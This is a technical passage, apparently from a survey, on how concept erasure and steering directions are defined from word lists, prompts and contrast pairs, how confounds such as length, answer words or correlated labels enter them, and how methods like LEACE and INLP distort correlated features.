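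They then tested how much the pairing matters by shuffling one side, so that "woman" might be paired with "father". One component clearly dominated with the original pairs, but none did after shuffling, and the ends of the leading direction no longer cleanly separated male from female words. For pairs describing social class, such as richest–poorest, shuffling instead produced a component that explained more variance than the one from the original pairs. A high share of explained variance therefore doesn't prove that a direction represents the intended concept.

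Van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, rebuilt these experiments from scratch because the original code was not public, and confirmed most of the results. Matched gender pairs again gave one dominant component, and shuffled pairs gave a gradual decline. In a few exceptions, shuffling raised the first component. In their shuffled version, "she" and "his" ended up at the same end of the direction. Pairs of random words gave a direction with no gendered words at either end. Antoniak and Mimno had reported, for Wikipedia articles, that the more similar two lists are, the less variance their direction explains. Van der Togt and colleagues found the same for Wikipedia and the *Times* but not for two collections of book reviews.

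The sensitivity to pairing comes from the principal component, not from the words. If x₁, …, xₙ are the vectors of the female words and y₁, …, yₙ those of the male words, the average difference is

(1/n) Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ) = x̄ − ȳ,

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the two lists. This is the same for every pairing. LEACE uses only this difference between the group means, along with the overall spread of the data, so shuffling would not affect it. Changing the words would.

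### First names as a definition of gender

Averaging also works with words that have no natural opposites, such as first names. Dev and Phillips (2019), in *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors*, took the ten most common male and ten most common female names in an embedding of Wikipedia, leaving out ambiguous ones such as "Hope". They defined the gender direction as the average of the female names minus the average of the male names, scaled to length 1. The dot product between this direction and the one from word pairs was 0.809, an angle of 36 degrees.

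Dev and Phillips erased each direction from all words and tested the result by ranking a list of professions, first by similarity to the average male term and then by similarity to the average female term. They computed the rank correlation between the two orders, where a correlation of 1 means that gender no longer affects the order. They ran the test once with gendered words as the terms and once with names.

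| Direction erased | Test with gendered words | Test with names |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.798 | 0.832 |
| From word pairs | 0.996 | 0.935 |
| From names | 0.943 | 0.999 |

Each eraser scores nearly perfectly when tested on the kind of words used to define it, and somewhat worse on the other kind. Anyone who evaluates an eraser with the word list that defined it will therefore overestimate how much gender it removed.

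An experiment that altered the training text shows the same dependence more sharply. Before training an embedding on Wikipedia, Dev and Phillips randomly swapped the words in 75 gendered pairs, so that half of the occurrences of "he" became "she", and so on. The score on the test with gendered words improved to 0.983, but the score on the test with names fell to 0.714 because the swaps left every name unchanged.

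Names carry information about ethnicity and age as well as gender. Dev and Phillips used the same averaging method to compute directions for both. The direction from European-American to Hispanic names was near the expected words "latino" and "hispanic", but also near "drugs" and "illegal". The direction between names popular in the early 1900s and names popular around 2000 correlated with words about age. Erasing these directions weakened the link between the names and pleasant or unpleasant words. On a standard association test, where 0 means no link, the score fell from 1.80 to 0.43 for African-American names, from 1.46 to 0.48 for Hispanic names and from 0.92 to 0.70 for age.

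A gender direction computed from a list of women's names and a list of men's names contains ethnicity or age only to the extent that the lists differ in them on average. If the women's names are mostly older than the men's, erasing the direction also removes some information about age. Matching the lists for age and ethnicity would prevent this, but choosing the most common names does not guarantee a match.

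### What a word list can specify

The difference between the two words in a pair has three parts:

xᵢ − yᵢ = g + s + hᵢ.

In this formula, g is the intended concept, s is everything else that separates the two sides in all the pairs, and hᵢ is whatever is peculiar to pair i, such as the verb "to man". If the hᵢ are unrelated, averaging over n pairs shrinks them by a factor of √n, so ten pairs reduce them to about a third of their size. A longer list does not shrink s, because every pair contains it.

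In the 2016 crowd test, the difference between "she" and "he" sorted stereotyped words such as "sewing" nearly as well as words that are gendered by definition, so it includes the stereotypes. This suited Bolukbasi and colleagues, who wanted to remove stereotypes. Someone who wanted to erase only the grammatical gender of pronouns could not isolate it by adding more pairs of the same kind.

A word list can't separate the senses of a word when the embedding has one vector per word, and it can't represent a concept that takes a whole sentence to express. It also doesn't directly specify what the edit should preserve, which requires another list, such as the 218 gender-specific words. Bolukbasi and colleagues' method accepts sets of three or more words as well as pairs, so lists can cover several religions or ethnic groups.

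### Concepts defined by a prompt

Researchers now also erase concepts from image generators, which turn a written prompt into a picture, for instance to stop a generator from imitating a living artist. A single word or name often defines the concept. If a user asks to remove "cat", the method changes the model so that this word no longer leads to pictures of cats. The request includes no contrasting word, so the user hasn't specified where the concept ends. Kittens presumably count, but tigers are less clear, because they belong to the cat family though few people who type "cat" mean a tiger.

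In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark around this problem. They gathered related concepts using language models and the category tree of ImageNet, a large image collection, and people checked the results. They then erased one concept at a time from the image generator Stable Diffusion and prompted it for the erased concept ("cat"), synonyms and paraphrases ("kitten", "tabby"), and things that only look similar ("tiger", "cheetah"). The table gives the percentage of pictures in which an automatic classifier recognized the prompted concept, averaged over ten erased objects. A good erasure method would score low in the first two columns and high in the third.

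| Method | Erased concept | Synonyms | Similar-looking concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 86.5 | 90.2 | 85.0 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 50.5 | 65.9 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 68.3 | 82.7 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 20.0 | 65.4 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 37.7 | 66.4 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 39.1 | 64.3 |

All five methods removed the word more thoroughly than the concept. After erasure with AdvUnlearn, "cat" and the other erased words almost never produced their concepts, but their synonyms still did 39% of the time. Four of the methods also lowered the model's score on similar-looking concepts by about 20 percentage points. UCE barely affected those concepts, but more than two-thirds of the synonyms still worked.

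The losses were larger for artists. After Receler erased one painter, the classifier recognized painters with a similar style in 23% of pictures, down from 69%, while paraphrases of the erased style still produced it 45% of the time. Receler thus suppressed similar painters more than it suppressed other names for the erased style. Human judges also tended to prefer the unedited model's pictures of concepts that erasure was not supposed to change.

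Amara and colleagues tried to repair the damage with a list of concepts to keep. When they erased "cat" and listed "tiger", "panther" and similar animals, the pictures of those animals improved, though not to their original quality. But cats reappeared more often as they added more related animals. Adding synonyms to the list of things to erase worked better. Pictures of related concepts then had fewer visible flaws, with an average quality score of 78.3, compared with 71.9 when they erased only the main word. Adding unrelated concepts did not help (71.4).

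Saha, Anguluri and Gaur (2026), in *To Erase, or Not to Erase*, build both lists into the eraser itself. Their method, PARSE, edits the vectors through which the words of a prompt influence the picture. Let the columns of E be perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions of the words to erase, and let the columns of R do the same for the words to keep. PARSE first removes from E everything that R explains, and then erases only what is left:

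E′ = orth((I − RRᵀ)E), P = I − E′E′ᵀ.

Here, I is the identity matrix, "orth" turns the remaining columns back into perpendicular unit vectors, and P is the eraser. P leaves any vector in the span of R unchanged.

Suppose, in a made-up example with two coordinates, that "fruit" is (1, 0) and "apple" is (1, 1). Erasing the whole direction of "apple" would turn "fruit" into (0.5, −0.5). If "fruit" is on the keep list, PARSE first subtracts the part that "apple" shares with it, then erases only the remaining direction, (0, 1). "Fruit" then doesn't change, and "apple" becomes (1, 0), the same as "fruit". Whatever a concept shares with the keep list survives, which may be why cats reappeared when Amara and colleagues kept more concepts related to cats. If the keep list spanned the whole space, PARSE would erase nothing.

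PARSE finds the words for both lists by querying the image generator. The generator starts from noise and removes it step by step, and a prompt changes each step in a characteristic way. Saha and colleagues measured this change for every item in the model's vocabulary, selected the items whose effect was most like the target's, and then checked sample pictures. "Fruit" steers the model much like "apple", but its pictures do not consistently contain apples, so it goes on the keep list.

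Their tests suggest that finding the right words contributes more to erasure than the subtraction does. With the full method, no direct request for a garbage truck produced one. Without the search for words, 52% of requests did, and without the subtraction, 1.2% did. The subtraction mainly protected other pictures. After nudity was erased, the model scored 14.24 with the subtraction and 15.20 without it on a common measure of image quality, where lower is better. The unedited model scored 14.23.

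This partly solves the problem of synonyms, since the model supplies words that a person might not think of. It helps less with concepts that no single vocabulary item expresses. Saha and colleagues list multi-word, compositional and context-dependent concepts as a limitation, because the search places vocabulary items in a fixed template such as "a photo of". For language models, researchers often describe such concepts with pairs of whole sentences or prompts instead.

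## How do contrasting examples define a concept, and what else do they contain?

Pairs of prompts can describe concepts that no single word expresses, such as a tendency to flatter the user. Researchers collect texts that show the concept and texts that don't, run all of them through the model, and record a representation of each, often at the last word. If h(x) is the representation of text x, and each of n pairs consists of a positive text xᵢ⁺ and a negative text xᵢ⁻, the direction for the concept is

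δ = (1/n) Σ [h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻)].

A concept's direction can be computed by averaging the differences in a model's activations between paired positive and negative texts. This average equals the mean activation on the positive texts minus the mean on the negative ones, so the method also works for unpaired texts. An earlier method used a single pair. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) averages over hundreds of varied pairs to reduce noise.

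To erase the concept, we replace each representation x with x − (x · u)u, where u is δ scaled to length 1. Bolukbasi and colleagues used the same projection for gender. The projection makes the two means equal, so the label is linearly guarded on these data. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* warns that a few outliers can shift a mean, and therefore the direction. *MidSteer* proves that this projection is identical to LEACE when the representations have mean zero and are whitened.

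Most research on contrast pairs concerns steering, which means adding a multiple of δ to a model's representations while it generates text, so that it behaves more like the positive examples. Steering experiments are good evidence about what the direction contains, because it is the same direction whether someone adds it or removes it, but they are weaker evidence about what a model loses when someone projects it out.

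A theorem by EleutherAI, the research group behind LEACE, connects the two uses. If a linear predictor with weights β predicts the labels better than a constant does, under any of the usual classification losses, then β · δ is positive. Suppose the labels are meant to mark true statements, but the model instead tracks which statements people commonly believe. If a linear readout of common belief also helps to predict the labels, adding δ increases that readout. Projecting δ out also changes the readout, by −(x · u)(β · u), unless the representation x has no component along u.

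### Every average difference enters the direction

Suppose that a representation is roughly a sum of contributions from properties such as the concept, the topic and the length of the text. Let vₖ be the direction for property k, and let āₖ⁺ and āₖ⁻ be its average amounts in the positive and negative texts. Then

δ = Σₖ (āₖ⁺ − āₖ⁻) vₖ.

Each property's weight is the difference between its two averages. The formula treats the intended concept like any other property.

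For example, take 100 pairs that all differ by the concept c. The positive text is longer in 70 pairs and shorter in 30, always by the same amount, and ℓ is the change in the representation that this amount causes. The direction is

δ = (100c + 70ℓ − 30ℓ)/100 = c + 0.4ℓ.

If c and ℓ are perpendicular unit vectors, δ is about 22 degrees from c. Erasing δ removes 14% of the squared norm of ℓ and leaves 14% of that of c. Two texts of equal length that used to differ by c now differ by about 0.14c − 0.34ℓ, so a probe trained on texts of equal length could still detect the concept. A linear probe trained on the original pairs would not detect it, because the extra length of the positive texts cancels this remainder on average.

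If the positive text is longer in 50 pairs and shorter in 50, the length terms cancel and δ = c, provided the amounts also balance. If 50 positive texts are longer by 100 words and 50 are shorter by 10, the average gap is still 45 words. Leaving the balance to chance is also risky with few pairs. Randomly choosing which text is longer in each of 100 pairs typically leaves a length weight of about 0.1. As with word lists, more pairs reduce this chance imbalance but not a systematic one.

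Published contrast pairs often differ in more than the trait they are named after. One formality pair in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts drafting a professional email about quarterly performance with texting a friend about how the quarter went, so the prompts also differ in medium and recipient. If the other pairs are similar, the formality direction partly separates emails from text messages.

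The pairs can agree and still contain a confound, a property that differs between the two sides along with the concept. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared 36 datasets and found that steering works better when the differences within individual pairs point in nearly the same direction as their average. But if the positive text had been longer in all of the example's 100 pairs, the differences would have agreed perfectly, and δ would have been c + ℓ.

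### The answer label in language inference

An August 2026 study found a confound of this kind that completely separated the two sides. The study was trying to correct a reasoning error in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta. The model read a premise and a hypothesis and had to answer "entailment" or "contradiction". It answered "entailment" almost every time, so it recognized 99.9% of the entailments and none of the contradictions. For example, it would answer "entailment" when the premise was that Alice is married to Bob and the hypothesis was that Alice is married to Alice.

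The researchers took 100 contradictions that the model had answered correctly when prompted with solved examples, and 100 that it had answered incorrectly. They subtracted the mean representation of the failures from that of the successes to get a direction. Using only contradictions controlled for the type of problem but not for the answer word. Because only two answers were possible, every success ended in the word "contradiction" and every failure in the word "entailment". The direction therefore included the full difference between the two answer words.

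The vector seemed to work very well. When the researchers added it only on contradiction problems, the model got all of them right. They then ran a cross-rule transfer test, which applies the vector to rules that the model already handles correctly at least 95% of the time. One such rule is that if Alice is a friend of Bob, then Bob is a friend of Alice. A real improvement in reasoning should not change these answers, but accuracy on 500 problems fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and all 298 wrong answers were "contradiction". A vector built from the model's failures on MultiNLI similarly lowered accuracy to 35.4% on MultiNLI problems the model had mastered.

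The likely explanation is how a language model chooses its next word. It scores each candidate by the dot product of the final representation with a vector w for that word. Adding αv near the end of the computation changes the score by roughly αv · w. If v is parallel to the difference between the vectors for "contradiction" and "entailment", this gives one answer a fixed bonus. The researchers did not measure the angle between v and that difference, but they tested the bonus directly by adding a constant to the score of "contradiction" without editing any representation. This gave the same accuracy as steering on three other reasoning benchmarks. Adding v only at the answer word had the full effect, while adding it only during the reasoning before the answer had none.

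They also tried three changes to the method:

- Using the leading principal component instead of the mean difference barely helped. Accuracy on the rules that the model had mastered still fell, to 44.2%.
- Steering at layer 2 instead of layer 13 raised accuracy only from 63.4% to 78.9%, and turned 3,465 correct answers into wrong ones.
- The results for weaker steering are inconsistent. The study states that no strength restored the contradictions without damaging the other rules, but its own table shows perfect accuracy on the original mix of problems at strengths from 0.25 to 1. At 1.5, the strength selected for steering, accuracy was 68%.

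Weaker steering may therefore do less harm than the main result suggests. That would still not show improved reasoning, because a fixed bonus also gives perfect accuracy if the model's scores already separate contradictions from entailments and only its decision threshold is wrong.

None of these changes removes the answer word from the contrast. The answer word would cancel out only if the failures also included entailments that the model had wrongly called contradictions, and the successes also included entailments that it had answered correctly. The model almost never called an entailment a contradiction, so the failures needed for a balanced set barely existed.

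The study only added the vector. An eraser fitted to the same contrast would remove whatever separates the two answer words at that point in the computation. The model might then choose between them less accurately while still representing the logical relation. Someone who saw the drop in accuracy could wrongly conclude that the eraser had removed the model's representation of contradiction.

### Age and gender in image editing

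Examples that a language model writes can also introduce confounds. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (Ekin and Gandelsman, 2026) edits pictures by adding a direction to the representation of the prompt that an image generator receives. Gradually increasing the strength makes a person smile more or look older. A language model writes the contrasting prompts.

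In one demonstration, the prompts for old people mostly described men and those for young people described women, as in "a shot of a young woman". Moving along the resulting age direction also changed the person's gender, as the formula for δ predicts. If 80% of the old people and 20% of the young people were men, for instance, the direction would be age plus 0.6 times the difference between men and women. Projecting out this direction would remove some information about gender and leave some about age.

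Ekin and Gandelsman made two changes. They asked the language model for balanced pairs, such as a young person and an old person in otherwise identical prompts. They also averaged only the representations of the words that express the concept, here "young" and "old", instead of those of the whole prompt. In their example pictures, age changes with much less effect on gender, though they did not measure that effect. Because they made both changes at once, the pictures don't show how much each contributed. They also noticed in preliminary tests that smaller language models wrote more repetitive pairs, which weakened the balancing.

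### Repairs in the data

The most direct fix is to make the two texts in a pair differ only in the concept. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) does this by putting each of 100 subjects generated by a language model into two template sentences, such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". Profession, grammar and length cancel out within each pair. The drawback is that the concept appears only in very short sentences of one form. When a dataset has several answers to the same question, *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) contrasts those answers, which keeps the topic the same.

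*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) shows how much it can matter to match contrasting examples on format. It examines probes meant to detect whether a prompt comes from a test of the model or from ordinary use. In the usual training data, test prompts also have a typical format, such as multiple choice. A probe trained on these data classified 94.5% of ordinary requests rewritten in a test format as tests. Training on paired rewrites, in which format no longer indicated whether a prompt was a test, cut this to 7.2%. The new probe also recognized all the test prompts rewritten in a casual format. These were trained probes, but a mean difference computed from the usual data would also include the difference in format.

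Images are harder to match, because a handwritten "2" and a handwritten "3" usually also differ in features such as style and stroke width. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) therefore pairs the images so that the total distance between the representations of partners is as small as possible. This reduces the unrelated variation in each pair's difference, but if every image is used once, the average difference δ is the same for any pairing. Matching changes δ only if it affects which examples go into the dataset or how often they count.

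Another option is to rewrite existing texts so that only the concept changes. The survey *Large Language Models and Causal Inference in Collaboration* (2024) says that such a counterfactual text must belong to a different class, differ by as few words as possible, and still make sense. Kaushik and colleagues had people edit texts in this way for two datasets, which *PairCFR* (2024) uses for comparison. Language models can rewrite texts faster, though the survey notes that their counterfactuals may be poor on more complicated tasks.

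Rewriting texts to make contrasting pairs can introduce a new difference between the two sides. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) found that very small edits sometimes failed to change the sentiment of a film review and tended to produce less grammatical text. In one supposedly positive review, a film became a "loose collection of intelligible analogies". If all the positive texts are rewritten and all the negative ones are originals, the direction will also include the features that distinguish edited text from original text. Rewriting negative originals as positive for half of the pairs, and positive originals as negative for the other half, should cancel most of this difference.

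The choice of negative examples matters too. To find features for sports, *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) contrasts 5,000 sports articles with 5,000 business articles. It reports that this gives more specific features than contrasting sports with all other topics. But the mean difference between these two sets of articles would represent sports minus business, so erasing it would also remove some information about business. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) controls the contrast between two words more closely by describing each with a list of clues. The lists for "bank" and "treasury" share clues that fit both, such as "money", and differ in clues such as "teller" and "bonds". The shared clues should cancel, leaving what distinguishes the two words.

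Balancing a known confound does not guarantee that the rest of the direction is the intended concept. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) computed directions for 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions about behavior. They randomized whether the desired answer was A or B, and where relevant whether it was Yes or No, so that the letter and word would average out. But the effect of steering often still depended strongly on which letter or word stood for the desired answer. For several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the inputs. They suspect that some of these vectors encode spurious factors instead of the behavior. Further balancing of the letters and words would not help, because they were already randomized.

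### Repairs after computing the direction

Sometimes nobody knows about a confound in advance, or the data needed to balance it don't exist. Two methods from 2026 try to remove confounds from the direction itself.

In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) split a mean difference into parts. They match the representation of each word in the positive texts with the most similar one in the negative texts and subtract the two. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns 16 directions and rebuilds each difference from about four of them. To interpret a direction, they add it to the model's representations and ask a language model what changed in the responses. Other language models then select directions that are relevant and don't overlap.

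In one test, the positive texts were biomedical questions and answers from the PubMedQA dataset, and the negative texts were general instructions. Steering with the full mean difference pushed responses toward a mixture of topics, while steering with its parts had narrower effects. For one model, the parts corresponded to cell signaling, medical treatment, research findings, and disease. Hiramatsu and colleagues had a language model name the main concept that steering introduced into each of 128 responses, then measured how similar the names were. Across two layers in each of two models, the average similarity was 0.14 to 0.21 for the full difference and 0.33 to 0.46 for the selected parts. Applying the same selection to randomly chosen differences also increased consistency, so the selection explains some of this gain.

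In concept erasure, such a decomposition could reveal that a contrast meant to capture medicine also contains the style of research papers. Someone still has to decide which parts belong to the concept. Hiramatsu and colleagues measured the effects of adding the parts, so their similarity scores do not show that projecting one out would remove only its topic.

Contrastive Covariance Steering, which Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) present in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, uses texts about other concepts to recognize confounds. It has three steps:

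1. Compute the mean representation for each concept, and subtract the average of all these means from the target's mean. This gives the raw direction δ.
2. For each concept, compute a scatter matrix, which describes how far its texts lie from that common average in every direction. Subtract r times the average scatter matrix of the other concepts from the target's, where r sets how strongly to penalize shared variation.
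3. Take the k leading eigenvectors of the result. These are directions in which the target's texts spread out much more than the others do. If P is the projection onto them, the cleaned direction is Pδ.

Xenos and colleagues tested this by deliberately introducing a confound: for ten concepts, they drew about 90% of the examples from a single cluster of topics. The raw direction pointed mostly toward the topic, with a cosine of 0.85, and its steering score fell by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306. The score combines how well a response expresses the concept, follows the instruction and reads as fluent text. The cleaned direction had a cosine of only 0.07 with the topic and scored 0.543, 88% of its score on balanced data. Removing the known topic direction gave 0.583, so the cleaning method recovered most of the loss without topic labels. In a separate study with 23 raters and 296 responses, raters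 preferred the cleaning method's output to each alternative's in 58% to 67% of comparisons.

The method relies on the other concepts' texts varying along the confound. A property found only in the target's texts looks like part of the concept, and the second step may even favor it. The answer word in the inference study could therefore remain if none of the comparison texts contained it.

Using Pδ for erasure has a further consequence. Projecting it out of the representations reduces the difference between the two means from δ to

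δ − Pδ = (I − P)δ.

This remainder is what the method filtered out. Unless it is zero, the means still differ, and a linear probe can still predict the label from the confound, such as topic. A standard test would count this as incomplete erasure, even if the concept itself were gone. Balancing the data avoids this problem because it removes the confound from δ before anyone fits the eraser. Without balancing, an eraser can spare the confound only if the label is allowed to remain linearly predictable.

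## What is erased when the labels correlate with something else?

The confounds in contrast pairs were mostly by-products, such as text length or the last word of an answer. Often, though, the correlated property is the one the representations are used to predict. Someone who erases gender from the biographies still wants to predict occupations, and a hospital that erases information about chest tubes still wants others to be able to detect collapsed lungs. Because the two labels are correlated in the data, erasing one can make the other harder to predict.

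### Two parts of the covariance

He and colleagues split the data into strata, which are groups of examples that share one value of a second label W, such as profession. For a binary W, the law of total covariance then gives

Cov(X, Z) = (1 − q)c₀ + qc₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(m₁ − m₀).

Here q is the share of examples with W = 1. Within each stratum, the vectors c₀ and c₁ are the covariances of the representation with Z, ρ₀ and ρ₁ are the average values of Z, and m₀ and m₁ are the mean representations. The first two terms describe how the representation varies with gender among people of the same profession. The last term comes from differences between the professions, and it is large when the two professions have very different shares of women and very different mean representations.

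Suppose a representation has two coordinates, (z, w), where z is +1 for women and −1 for men, and w is +1 for nurses and −1 for surgeons. Half of the people are women, half are nurses, and z and w agree for 80% of people, so their correlation is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

The average z is 0.6 among nurses and −0.6 among surgeons. Within each profession, z has a variance of 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 and w does not vary, so c₀ and c₁ are both (0.64, 0). The mean representations are (0.6, 1) for nurses and (−0.6, −1) for surgeons. The formula gives

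Cov(X, z) = (0.64, 0) + 0.25 × 1.2 × (1.2, 2) = (0.64, 0) + (0.36, 0.6) = (1, 0.6).

A direction for gender alone would be (1, 0). The actual direction is 31 degrees away from it, and its entire profession component comes from the last term. That term can be nonzero even if the model doesn't represent gender. If the representation contained only w, the covariance within each profession would be zero, but the covariance with z would still be 0.6, so a linear eraser for gender would remove profession.

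### What remains after erasure

Linear guardedness requires every remaining feature to have zero covariance with z. A weighted sum az + bw has covariance a + 0.6b with z, which is zero only for multiples of w − 0.6z. Every linear eraser that guards gender therefore leaves at most this one quantity. LEACE turns (z, w) into (0, w − 0.6z).

| Group | Share of people | Profession coordinate before | Profession coordinate after |
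|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurses | 40% | 1 | 0.4 |
| Male nurses | 10% | 1 | 1.6 |
| Female surgeons | 10% | −1 | −1.6 |
| Male surgeons | 40% | −1 | −0.4 |

Women now average 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 1.6 = 0, and so do men, so no linear predictor of gender can beat a constant one. But some distances between nurses and surgeons have changed. Female nurses and male surgeons, the typical members of each profession, were 2 apart and are now 0.8 apart, while male nurses and female surgeons have gone from 2 apart to 3.2. Two people of the same gender but different professions are still 2 apart.

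Gender also remains easy to predict when the profession is known. Female nurses, for example, are at 0.4 and male nurses at 1.6. This is because LEACE has made the two parts of the covariance cancel without removing either. After erasure, the part within professions is −0.384 and the part that runs through profession is +0.384. The cancellation depends on the 80% agreement in the fitting data. In data where gender and profession are unrelated, the same eraser would give women an average of −0.6 and men an average of 0.6, and a linear probe could predict gender again.

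In this noiseless example, a classifier can still tell every nurse from every surgeon by the sign of the coordinate. Real representations are noisy, so the next table uses the same example with random noise of standard deviation 1 added to the profession coordinate. It shows how often the best possible classifier gets the profession right after LEACE erases gender. Before erasure, a classifier that uses only this coordinate is right 84% of the time.

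| Agreement of gender and profession | Typical people | Atypical people | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 60% | 79% | 88% | 83% |
| 80% | 66% | 95% | 71% |
| 90% | 58% | 96% | 62% |
| 99% | 51% | 98% | 51% |

Erasure does little harm to the classifier when the correlation is weak. When the correlation is strong, the classifier performs very badly for the people who make up most of the data. It improves for atypical people, but they are too few to have much effect on overall performance.

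He and colleagues prove that the conflict is general. Suppose the average of a linear score depends on profession but is the same for women and men within each profession. Because 80% of the women but only 20% of the men are nurses, the overall averages for women and men must then differ, which linear guardedness forbids. Any linear score whose average still depends on profession must therefore also differ on average between women and men in the same profession. He and colleagues also derive how far the groups move when the scores of men and women are equally well separated. If β is the difference between the two shares, here 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, the separation of typical pairs is multiplied by 1 − β and that of atypical pairs by 1 + β, which gives the 0.8 and 3.2 above.

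### Collapsed lungs and chest tubes

Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so the labels for collapsed lungs and chest tubes are strongly correlated in the hospital's X-rays. Of the images with a tube, 88% show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. He and colleagues used LEACE to erase tubes from the representations of a model trained on chest X-rays, then trained new classifiers to detect collapsed lungs. They report the probability that a classifier scores a random image with a collapsed lung above a random image without one. Guessing would give 0.5.

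For a linear classifier this fell from 0.907 to 0.731. About 73% of the loss came from pairs in which one image had a tube and the other did not. When the comparison images showed neither a tube nor a collapsed lung, the score dropped from 0.95 to 0.61 for treated collapsed lungs, but only from 0.89 to 0.81 for untreated ones. Before erasure the treated cases were easier to detect, which suggests that the classifier was partly detecting tubes. Losing that shortcut is arguably an improvement, but erasure went too far and made the treated cases harder to detect than the untreated ones, as with the female nurses in the example.

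A small neural network's score fell much less, from 0.918 to 0.897, so most of the information about the lungs remained in a form that a linear classifier could not use. Information about the tubes also remained. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the strongest attack ranked an image with a tube above an image without one with probability 0.77, down from 0.87 before erasure.

Weaker correlations did less damage. Across 85 pairs of attributes from CelebA, a collection of face photographs, the loss from pairs of photographs that differed in the erased attribute averaged 0.011 to 0.014 for linear classifiers, depending on the model. In the third of attribute pairs with the strongest correlations, where β averaged 0.23, the loss was 0.031 to 0.039. He and colleagues predicted these losses from measurements made before erasure, with an average error of about 0.003. For the X-rays, they predicted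 a loss of 0.146, and the actual loss was 0.128.

### Why a trained probe uses correlates

INLP uses trained probes instead of class means, so the effect of a correlate depends on what the probes learn. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, by Kumar, Tan and Sharma, examines this effect and defines successful erasure causally. A feature belongs to the concept if it changes when someone changes the concept in the input, and an eraser should remove those features without altering the main-task features.

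They analyze a probe that maximizes its margin, which is the distance from its decision boundary to the nearest training example. A probe trained with the usual logistic loss approaches this solution if a linear boundary can separate the classes and training runs long enough. In their setting, which favors the probe, the concept and the task have separate coordinates, and the concept's coordinates alone predict its label perfectly, so the probe doesn't need the task features. They prove that it will use them anyway if, among the examples nearest to the boundary, the task features also separate the two concept labels.

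The proof starts from the best probe that uses only the concept's features and tilts it by a small angle θ toward the task features. An example's distance from the boundary becomes cos θ times the old distance plus sin θ times a contribution from the task features. Multiplying by cos θ shrinks the old distance by a fraction of about θ²/2, while the added term is roughly proportional to θ, which is much larger when θ is small. For the nearest examples the contribution is positive by assumption, so they move away from the boundary. The other examples were already farther away, and a small enough tilt keeps them beyond the old margin. The tilted probe therefore has a larger margin than the original.

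In the example with nurses and surgeons, the condition fails. All four groups are at distance 1 from the boundary between women and men, and using profession to predict gender would bring the atypical groups closer to it, so the probe with the largest margin uses gender alone. The probe tilts toward profession after a small change, such as biographies of male nurses and female surgeons expressing gender more clearly, with a gender coordinate of ±1.5 instead of ±1. The people nearest to the boundary are then all typical, and profession perfectly separates the women among them from the men. The best weights become 1 for gender and 0.25 for profession, a tilt of 14 degrees, and the margin grows from 1 to 1.21.

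The number of people in each group does not affect the tilt. It is 14 degrees whether the atypical groups make up half of the data or consist of one male nurse and one female surgeon. The tilt comes from the position of the nearest examples, so it can occur even when gender and profession are uncorrelated in the data.

### The effect on INLP and adversarial training

Kumar and colleagues show that such a probe damages the task features in INLP's first round, because projecting out the tilted direction mixes the two coordinates. Suppose a profession classifier uses only the profession coordinate and scores both female and male nurses 1. After the projection in the modified example, it scores female nurses 0.71 and male nurses 1.29, so its output now depends on gender. Later projections can't undo the mixing. In the extreme case where a probe uses only task features, the projection removes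 those features and leaves the concept intact.

INLP can also remove too much in later rounds. In the original example, the first round removes only the gender coordinate. But profession still predicts gender with 80% accuracy, so the second probe uses profession, and removing that leaves nothing. LEACE would have left the distorted coordinate w − 0.6z. Kumar and colleagues prove more generally that each round shrinks the representation as long as its probe finds a new direction in which the representation is nonzero, so enough rounds can reduce it to zero.

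Kumar and colleagues also study adversarial removal, which trains the model itself instead of editing its finished representations. The model learns the main task while a probe is trained to predict the concept from the model's representations, and the training objective rewards the model when the probe fails. But the probe's accuracy is ambiguous. If the task label agrees with the concept label 80% of the time, the probe can reach 80% accuracy on a clean representation, which encodes only the task, and also on one that keeps some of the concept. Kumar and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a representation that keeps some of the concept can also have a larger margin on the main task, in which case training will favor it over the clean one.

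### A classifier that never used the concept

The proofs assume a fixed encoder with neatly separated features, which real models rarely have. Kumar and colleagues therefore ran experiments on four datasets without making these assumptions.

| Dataset | Main task | Concept label |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Does the hypothesis contradict the premise? | The hypothesis contains a negation word |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Does the tweet mention another user? | The author's gender, judged from a LinkedIn name and photograph |
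| Twitter-AAE | Is the tweet positive or negative? | The dialect label, which they call race |
| Synthetic-Text | Does the text contain a number word, such as "fifteen"? | The text is long |

The experiment used 10,000 examples from each of three real datasets and 1,000 synthetic texts. Each synthetic text was a list of ten random words, and adding the word "pad" ten times made it longer. This changed the concept, length, directly and showed how the classifier responded.

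Kumar and colleagues also varied how strongly the two labels were correlated. They measured this with κ (kappa), the share of examples on which the task label and the concept label agree. This κ is unrelated to the agreement statistic of the same name. A κ of 0.5 means no correlation, and a κ of 1 means that the labels always match. In the nurses and surgeons example, κ is 0.8. By changing the proportions of the four groups, they created versions of each dataset with κ from 0.5 to 0.99.

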